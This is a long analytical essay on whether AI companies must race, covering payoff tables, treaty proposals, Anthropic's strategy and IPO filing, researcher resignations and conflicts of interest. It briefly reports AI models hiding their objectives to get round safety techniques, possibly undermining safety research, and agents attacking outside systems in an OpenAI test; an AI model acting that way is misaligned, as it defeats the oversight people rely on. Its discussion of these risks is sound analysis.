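Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 3 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if they both slowed. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs already include the fear of disaster, which is part of why racing together is worth only 3. A chief executive in this position can truthfully say that the race is dangerous, that they wish it would stop, and that they won't be the first to stop.

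A promise to slow down does not help by itself, because even if A believes that B will keep its promise, A gets more by breaking its own. An enforceable agreement changes the payoffs. Suppose a company that races after agreeing to slow down faces a penalty of 4. Racing then brings 4 instead of 8 against a slower rival, and −1 instead of 3 against another racer, so each company does better by slowing down whatever the other does. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if inspectors caught every cheat. If they caught only half, a penalty of 4 would average 2, which is exactly what cheating gains, so companies would do no better by complying than by cheating.

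This is why people who want to stop the race care so much about inspection. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. Officials would have to approve and monitor training runs above 10²². To make cheating hard, the coalition would track down the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than about $500,000 worth of them outside monitored buildings.

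Scher and colleagues accept the builders' premise that if only cautious people stop, others will carry on, but they reject the conclusion the builders draw from it. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They also admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

The conclusion that racing is unavoidable depends heavily on the 8 in the table, which assumes that winning alone is good for the winner. But a company that loses control of its AI suffers along with everyone else. If that danger cut the value of racing alone from 8 to 5, a company that trusted its rival to slow would do better by slowing too. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so the two companies could end up either both racing or both slowing. Good evidence of each other's restraint would be enough to keep them both slow, with no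 penalty for racing. The more seriously a builder takes the danger, the weaker the claim that a race is unavoidable.

Governments can also change the incentives. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. A company that says it cannot slow down alone therefore has a strong reason to support binding rules on itself and its rivals, and its record on such rules is one way to test whether it is sincere.

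### Setting standards from the front

Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". In the second of his pacing essays, he explained that this means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and letting competition push other companies to follow. It does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

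The best recent evidence for this came after his September essay, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on independent evaluators within days, as Outlook India reported. By December, the companies' practice looked weaker than what Anthropic had announced. Mowshowitz wrote that they were doing good by letting evaluators in, but were not giving them full employee-like access because they had intellectual property to protect.

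A careful newcomer can make the world safer or more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 10% without the newcomer. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of being first to build superhuman AI, and the risk in that case is 5%. Its rivals have a 70% chance of being first, and the risk in that case is still 10%. The total risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5%, so joining makes disaster less likely.

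Now suppose that having another competitor makes everyone hurry, raising the risk to 8% if the newcomer wins and 13% if a rival does. The total risk becomes 30% of 8% plus 70% of 13%, or 11.5%, and the world would have been safer if the careful company had never existed. The newcomer is still much more careful than its rivals, but that does not show that its existence makes the field safer.

In this example the newcomer's own care lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points, so the benefit disappears once the extra competition adds more than 1.5 points to everybody's risk. Because rivals win most of the time, the newcomer's effect on them matters more than its own conduct. If its example made them more careful and cut their risk from 10% to 8%, and nobody hurried, the total would fall to 7.1%. Amodei believes that Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk, which amounts to saying that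 it has done more to make its rivals careful than to make them hurry. He says the company's record supports this, but nobody has measured either effect.

The founders of OpenAI made a similar case in 2015, and several people who later left the company founded Anthropic. Both groups set out to be more careful than the existing companies and became new competitors to them.

The example also shows how a good motive can become a reason to race. With the first set of numbers, raising the newcomer's chance of winning from 30% to 50% cuts the total risk from 8.5% to 7.5%. An employee who believes those numbers has an unselfish reason to keep the company ahead, and will tend to overlook how much this speeds up everyone else.

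Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, described this happening at Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, rose to lead a team building research infrastructure, and left about three months before writing the letter. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research that makes models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually its people came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Zarkesh still believes that the founders' premise was sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but found that any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind had to clear a very high bar. This is one person's account, but its outline matches Amodei's own change of emphasis. He now writes that the Race to the Top works better from the lead.

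Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to the top is also racing to superintelligence, and induces its rivals to do both. He thinks that might be worthwhile if the "top" were good enough, but that Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the Race to the Top still works without the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy makes sense only if competence and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and says that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

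Anthropic's conduct supports both sides. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and not selling to companies based in China. Calvin listed deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. He also cited the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were true, concern for safety would require Anthropic to stay ahead of its rivals, whatever the danger.

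### Safety research and the benefits of AI

In the September essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety research. A company that trains its own models can also examine them at every stage and use what it learns in the next one.

But this is a reason to have access to strong models, which is possible without building stronger ones. METR, an outside evaluator, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, and governments could require companies to admit many more outsiders on the same terms. If researchers have barely begun to learn what they can from today's models, that is a reason to study them before training the next. So the need for access supports staying close to the frontier, but gives little reason to advance it.

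His argument about the benefits is stronger. He wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", and added that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, more people will die with every year of delay, and people who call for a pause should take those deaths into account.

The benefits of AI can be roughly compared with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these numbers, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 of a percentage point. Amodei thinks that an extra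 year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, the benefits of AI are no reason to hurry. They are a much better reason for someone like Jensen Huang, who thinks the warnings are exaggerated, than for the people who issue them.

A slowdown would not take away the benefits people already have. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop the development of more capable models but let people go on using existing ones. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up benefits that more capable AI could bring.

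### Democracies must lead

Amodei objects to letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first because, as he wrote in his June essay on policy, the technology could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". A government could use it for surveillance on a scale no police force could manage, or to command an army of drones that would obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse.

This is a serious reason to want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to compete with OpenAI and Google, since the United States leads if any American company does. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei wrote in November that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

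Racing could also fail to achieve its own aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States could lose the race, provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or win and then lose control of what it had built. It also argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Some evidence against this comes from Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). But a company's investment plan isn't a national policy, and the American companies have similar plans.

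Roussel and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether two rival countries must race. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium or researchers at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The result supports the institute's position, but the full derivation is in an appendix for readers to check.

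In the model each country either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing country wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W runs from 0, when losing costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both countries an amount C, which can be much larger than 1 because extinction would be worse than any defeat. The expected payoff to a country is

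P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that its own AI is safe if it wins (0.85 if it races, 1 if it pauses) and r is the same chance for its rival. The chance of winning depends on who is ahead, on how much speed racing adds, and on how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible.

The model has four possible outcomes:

- Safe Harmony: both countries pause, because a catastrophe would cost far more than winning could gain.
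- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears the catastrophe. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of this.
- Trust: each would pause if it were sure that the other would, but races if it is not.
- Subversion: the leading country pauses, while the one behind races to overtake it.

Whether countries race or pause depends above all on C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win. For two equally matched countries competing for a winner-takes-all prize, at the lowest level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the outcome depends on trust, and above 8.9 both pause even if neither trusts the other. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so countries pause more readily when they have less to fear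 from losing the race.

A government that took the warnings literally would judge extinction to be far more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, and in the model it would pause even if its rival raced. Neither Washington nor Beijing has paused, which suggests that their leaders do not believe the warnings, or that the model leaves out something that matters to them. American officials talk as though winning were all that mattered. The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and notes that such statements assume the largest possible advantage for the winner, the case in which an agreement is hardest to reach.

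In the same opinion piece, Aditya Sinha reads Amodei's September essay as a plan for Subversion, because Amodei assumed that China would not stop and wanted to hold it back with chip export controls. Sinha argues that in the model, the country behind stops racing when its fear of the catastrophe grows, and that cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. The formulas support his argument about the prospects for agreement, because a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing.

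But a wider gap also makes the follower less likely to win. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower wins about 38% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is a little under 6%. If the lead doubles, that risk falls to about 1%. So chip controls could make the world safer in the model while putting an agreement with China further out of reach, and Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement.

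The model has only two players, who choose once and consider a catastrophe equally bad. In the real contest, at least four companies are racing in the United States alone, and they disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to achieve with more players. They also assume that pausing removes all the risk, which makes a pause look better than it would if researchers could not solve the safety problem before it ended.

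### Leaving or staying

Even if a company's reasons are good, its employees still have to decide what to do themselves. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes their decision in terms the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in 1970. People who think an institution is going wrong can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). An AI researcher who leaves can speak freely but loses access and influence.

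Leaving usually protects the person who leaves, as when a customer stops buying a bad product. But a researcher who quits an AI company can still be harmed by its models. When the worry is extinction, resigning helps only if it changes how others continue the work. Resigning can also weaken dissent inside the company, because those who worry most are often the first to go.

Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, left even though he found the company's efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report of his interview with the Wall Street Journal. He concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of work unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He told Axios that he had not seen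 Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that an excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

In the thread, Coxon called accepting the race an arrogant gamble and wrote that a company doing so needed extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. He was optimistic that American companies could agree on pacing, though he thought that avoiding a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. These are objections to the builders' first reason. Coxon agrees that companies are in a race, but he does not think they have tried hard enough to get out of it.

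Two Anthropic employees who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, largely agreed with their colleague who resigned about the danger. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger leads research on a problem that he says the company has no plan to solve. That is an understandable reason to stay, since Anthropic would probably go on building with somebody else in his job if he left. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described the situation as a trap in which everybody seems to believe that the risk is real and nobody believes that they can stop alone.

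Coxon's resignation gave the people who stayed more of a voice. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that he urged researchers still at the companies to use the moment "to call for different conditions". By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to paddo, who thinks Coxon's post reached so many people because senior insiders publicly confirmed it. Hubinger and Marks might not have spoken so bluntly in public that week if he had not resigned, and their replies gave outsiders more than his word to rely on.

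Umoh points out that the longer people take part in work they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt to absolve themselves. Coxon had spent three years helping to train more capable models, and Zarkesh had spent nearly two at Anthropic. But people who leave early know less, and others take them less seriously.

Zarkesh's letter suggests that staying also harms judgement. After leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists who cover the industry, and was surprised by how much these changed Zarkesh's view. If working at a company makes its reasons for racing look better than they are, the employees best placed to object gradually lose the ability to see why they should. But many of the people Zarkesh talked to work on AI safety or write about AI's dangers for a living, so they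 were not a neutral sample either.

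## What AI experts stand to gain or lose by warning

Shaya Zarkesh thought that working at Anthropic had made the company's reasons for racing look better than they were. Conflicts of interest usually work this way. Few people decide to mislead anyone, but they tend to accept arguments more easily when those arguments suit their position. This bias is hard to correct for in AI because a person who warns of its risks has several interests, which often conflict.

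### The interests, one by one

- Shares and salaries push mostly towards reassurance, because they depend on the company selling more of its product and being free to build the next one. An employee whose shares have not yet vested also has a reason not to annoy the employer.
- Company valuation pushes both ways. A model that could endanger the world sounds like one that could also do a great deal of paid work, and investors pay for that. They pay less for a company that expects lawsuits, delays or a ban.
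- Recruitment pushes towards warning. Many of the researchers whom companies want to hire are worried themselves, and a company known for dismissing the danger would find it harder to attract them. Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.
- Rules that burden smaller rivals push large companies towards warning, because they can absorb the cost of audits and licences more easily than a start-up can. Critics call the result regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Rules that cover only the largest models have the opposite effect.
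- Research grants push scientists towards whatever the funder takes seriously. A charity that pays for work on extinction will receive applications about extinction, and a company that pays for work on faster training will receive applications about that.
- Book sales and reputation reward strong claims of either kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the same year two critics of the industry, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, called theirs *The AI Con*. Once people are known for a position, they also lose standing by changing it.
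- Legal liability usually pushes a company towards silence, because a public warning can later help to prove in court that it knew of a danger. Selling shares reverses the pressure, since investors can sue over a serious risk that the company failed to mention.
- Fear of provoking bans pushes towards silence or mild wording. A company that persuades a government that its product could kill everyone may find that the government believes it and acts.

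Angering a government can lose an AI company business. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the two sides are still in court. The dispute was over limits on use rather than warnings, but any executive thinking of criticising the government's approach to AI will have noticed it.

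### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). From then until November, Dario Amodei wrote about slowing AI down while his company was preparing to sell shares.

The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The closing price valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that employees and others are still due to receive (The Paypers). The seven founders together own about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A founder with $18 billion of stock at the offer price lost about $3.1 billion on paper between the first trade and the close.

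The Paypers' account of investors' expectations suggests that warnings did little to raise or lower Anthropic's valuation. In early October, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut that to about $1.5 trillion at most after a company briefing on its finances, and cut it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

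Investors could believe a warning of extinction and still ignore it, because a disaster that kills everyone would destroy all investments alike and so gives them no reason to prefer another company's shares. A data breach, a lawsuit or a delayed model hurts one company compared with its rivals. Warning of extinction therefore hurts a company less than admitting to a particular defect. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers working on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would handle the subject.

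Anthropic's lawyers included both kinds of risk in its IPO filing. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". It told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also wrote that the models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Nolan reported that a catastrophe might be too big for the whole insurance industry to cover.

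In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic had played down the danger of AI, because its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

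Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. In September, the month before the filing became public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limit binds everyone, as Amodei asked. But Anthropic still gave investors a reason to expect what he was asking governments to restrain.

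Anthropic's contracts also give it a reason not to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that the company has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so SpaceX's bill would take more than half of that. He puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can pay such bills only if its sales keep growing fast, and its sales depend on better models. The contract also gives Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and endorsed Amodei's essay in September, a financial interest in Anthropic's growth.

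Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the disclosure serves investors and contains little about the risks to everyone else. He wants a second prospectus for the public. Securities law explains the omission because it protects people who buy shares, and someone who loses a job to AI or dies in an attack that AI made possible may own no shares.

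OpenAI's leaders will soon have similar interests. The company may go public as early as 2027. The Paypers reports that OpenAI is seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It also reports, citing two people who spoke to Reuters, that OpenAI hurried to secure commitments before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Soon after AI leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in Undark why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He thought talking about a hypothetical catastrophe cost the companies far less than dealing with the errors, bias, surveillance and job losses that AI was already causing. He also called doomsaying "great marketing", since businesses and governments would be afraid of falling behind without a technology powerful enough to end humanity.

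Calo knew many of the signers and thought most of them were sincerely worried, but he argued that the warning served their interests whether or not they meant it. Part of his argument is less convincing now. He saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. In 2026, agents did attack outside systems during a test at OpenAI, though they did not come close to ending humanity.

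The accusation returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. The company gave access to a small group of organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, says he is about to drop it on you and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if he accepts you as a customer. Altman added that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. But he accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate and that some future models would need to be released differently.

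Altman was talking about his closest competitor, and he had signed the 2023 statement himself. His own company had done something similar in 2019, when it held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that OpenAI eventually released the model, and the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI. The column also cites research going back to the 1940s finding that admitting weaknesses can make an argument more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience. If so, a company could gain trust by warning even if nobody found the danger exciting.

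The Mythos episode fits the accusation only in part. Anthropic publicised the danger with a polished video while it was preparing to sell shares. But the danger was real, because Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and The Straits Times called the evidence unsettling. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, and that it probably lost much of its lead of several months by waiting (Mowshowitz). The decision to wait lost Anthropic sales but gained it attention, and outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone which mattered more to the people who made it.

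Mowshowitz found that Anthropic toned down its warnings in the document that invited the public to buy its shares. If the warnings were mainly advertising, the company would probably have emphasized them most there. Advertisers also choose dangers that flatter them, and Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence does not flatter the company. Customers do not always like Anthropic's caution either. Amodei says that rival companies win over biologists by pointing out that their models refuse fewer questions.

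Others complain, conversely, that the warnings are bad marketing. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) treated Amodei's habit of talking about AI's safety problem as a mistake in selling AI. In August, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei rejected calls for "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin". He wrote that most people now find promises to cure cancer deceptive, and that the way to win back trust was to actually cure it. According to Fortune (2026), he also argued that honesty about risk is no worse for public trust than ignoring the risk, and may be better. This is a reasonable defence of candour, but it means that Amodei cannot also claim to lose goodwill by warning.

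The journalist Brian Merchant, who covers technology and labour, argued in September that the story of all-powerful AI leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit" (*The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, 2026). He is less concerned with whether the speakers mean what they say. The companies can profit from the story even if they sincerely believe it and it is true.

### Money can also favour reassurance

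Before 2023, people who worried about AI usually accused the industry of playing down the risks. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared AI developers to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to the oil companies that rejected concerns about climate change. He argued that developers find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe because their careers, funding, prestige and stock options all depend on unobstructed progress. He added that they fear one concession will lead to others and finally to a ban, as happened with human cloning. He thought any ethics panel would flag this conflict of interest.

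Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has an interest too, since he has built his career on the dangers of AI. His theory did not anticipate that two years later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. It better predicted the companies' conduct, since they kept building the technology they had warned about, which protected nearly everything on his list.

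On 13 September 2026 Amodei made a similar charge against his own industry. The headline of the original interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), includes the words "For too long the industry lied". Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) gives a fuller version in Spanish. Amodei said the industry had lied to people about the technology having risks, because it wanted to present AI as positively as possible. He added that Anthropic had never done this, though too much of the industry had.

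The speaker accused competitors and exempted his own firm, and the public record supports his remark unevenly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said publicly in 2023 that AI might cause extinction. Companies that dismissed the danger may have sincerely disbelieved it, even if they were wrong. Lawsuits against tobacco companies brought out internal documents showing that the companies knew cigarettes were harmful while they denied it in public. The charge against AI companies has so far rested on insiders' accounts, such as Coxon's claim that executives choose calmer words for the press than they use in private.

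People who play down the risk also have stakes. In 2025, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, was reportedly among those who believed that Amodei wanted to control the whole industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia stood to lose sales in a slowdown, but it was also one of seven companies that bought a combined $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, Khaleej Times reported. It now profits from Anthropic as both a supplier and a shareholder.

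Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have even more to lose from some proposed rules. Developers can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a law requiring them to withdraw dangerous models could amount to a ban on open release. In October 2023, Meta was the best-known American company releasing such models. That month its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of spreading fear and lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Four months earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owned stakes in AI start-ups, had argued in an essay that the campaign for AI regulation included both sincere believers and executives who would profit from less competition.

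LeCun and Andreessen may be right about the effect of the rules, and neither their investments nor Amodei's shares show that any of them argues in bad faith. LeCun kept his opinion of the risk when he left Meta in late 2025, which suggests that the job had not produced it, though he left to start his own AI company. Amodei has also pointed to the sceptics' financial interests. In an interview that The Decoder summarised, he criticised executives with "20 trillion dollars of capital" for dismissing talk of safety as a bid for control. Each camp can describe the other's financial interests accurately, but that does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

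### What money does to published research

Researchers have studied the effect of industry money in other fields, including tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Writing a review requires weighing mixed evidence, so it is closer to judging the risks of AI than running a single experiment is.

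The effect in medicine is smaller but rests on many more studies. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues combined research on drug and medical device trials for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (margin of uncertainty 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent trials reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of sponsored trials would.

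The sponsored trials were at least as careful as the rest by the usual measures, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. So the difference probably comes from choices those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of it may be innocent, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed. The sponsored trials' conclusions also agreed less often with their results. A researcher with a conflict of interest can therefore report every number correctly and still slant the summary, which is the part most people read.

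Researchers have mostly measured how much industry money is in AI research, not how it affects the findings. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used a broader measure and found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

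Money also reaches researchers who stay at universities. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, found that large technology companies had funded more than half of the computer science professors whose funding could be traced at four leading North American universities. They too compared this with the tobacco industry, which funded academics partly to look responsible and partly to influence what they studied. Max Gnewuch, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, estimated that the industry-funded share of papers at ten top conferences rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. The funded papers were also much more likely to become highly cited, which could mean that funding increases a paper's influence or that companies are good at choosing strong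 researchers.

Readers cannot use these figures to work out how far to discount a forecast of catastrophe. A drug company has an interest in finding that its drug works, so readers know which way to correct, but an AI executive's interests could bias a forecast in either direction. Lundh and colleagues could also compare thousands of trials with sponsors against thousands without, whereas forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked against repeated outcomes. Finally, a tendency across a large group reveals little about any one member. For example, two of the 31 tobacco-linked reviews concluded that second-hand smoke was harmful.

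The research on drugs does support suspicion of narrower claims, such as a company's report that its own model passed a safety test. Much like a manufacturer reporting on its own drug, the company chooses the test, the comparison and which results to publish.

### Grants, friendships and causes

People outside the companies also have interests. A few wealthy donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is backed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, also an investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A researcher who depends on such grants and concludes that the danger is small weakens the case for the next grant. That does not make the research wrong, and donors who worry about extinction will naturally look for people who share the worry. Calo has a similar stake. He argued that warnings of extinction draw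 limited money and attention away from present harms, which he studies.

The donors and the company leaders also know each other. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. When it published the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised the foundation, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could therefore take these ties into account, but they rarely get such disclosures when a journalist quotes an expert. Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and became its president, and Karnofsky, by then her husband, went to work there in 2025. Some of the people who run outside evaluators have similar histories.

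Friendship can distort judgement more than money, because nobody thinks of it as an incentive. An employee who decides that the work is too dangerous may have to tell close friends that they are doing something terrible, and an activist who decides that the danger is exaggerated may have to tell friends that their warnings are mistaken. Pride can distort judgement too. Yampolskiy, drawing on the risk researcher Seth Baum, suggested that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because a machine that outdoes them threatens their self-worth. Others may enjoy believing that they are among the few who can save the world.

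Agreement among researchers is also less informative when they belong to the same social circles. Suppose ten researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Their agreement is quite informative if they reached that figure separately, from different evidence, but it may count for little more than a single opinion if they attended the same seminars, read the same essays and persuaded one another.

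## How much a warning from an interested expert is worth

An executive whose shares rise when people fear AI can still be right that AI is dangerous, so it is a fallacy to reject the warning because of that financial interest. But most people cannot examine an unreleased model and have to rely on what the executive says. The more likely the executive would be to give the same warning if there were no danger, the less it should change their minds.

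### One warning in numbers

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the insiders at an AI company have seen signs of serious danger, and an 80% chance that they will warn the public if they have. Suppose also that warnings attract investors and recruits, so insiders who have seen nothing would still warn 40% of the time. These numbers are invented.

Among 1,000 such companies, 100 have seen danger, and 80 of those warn. Of the other 900, 360 also warn. So 80 of the 440 warnings come from companies that have seen danger, and hearing a warning raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 18%.

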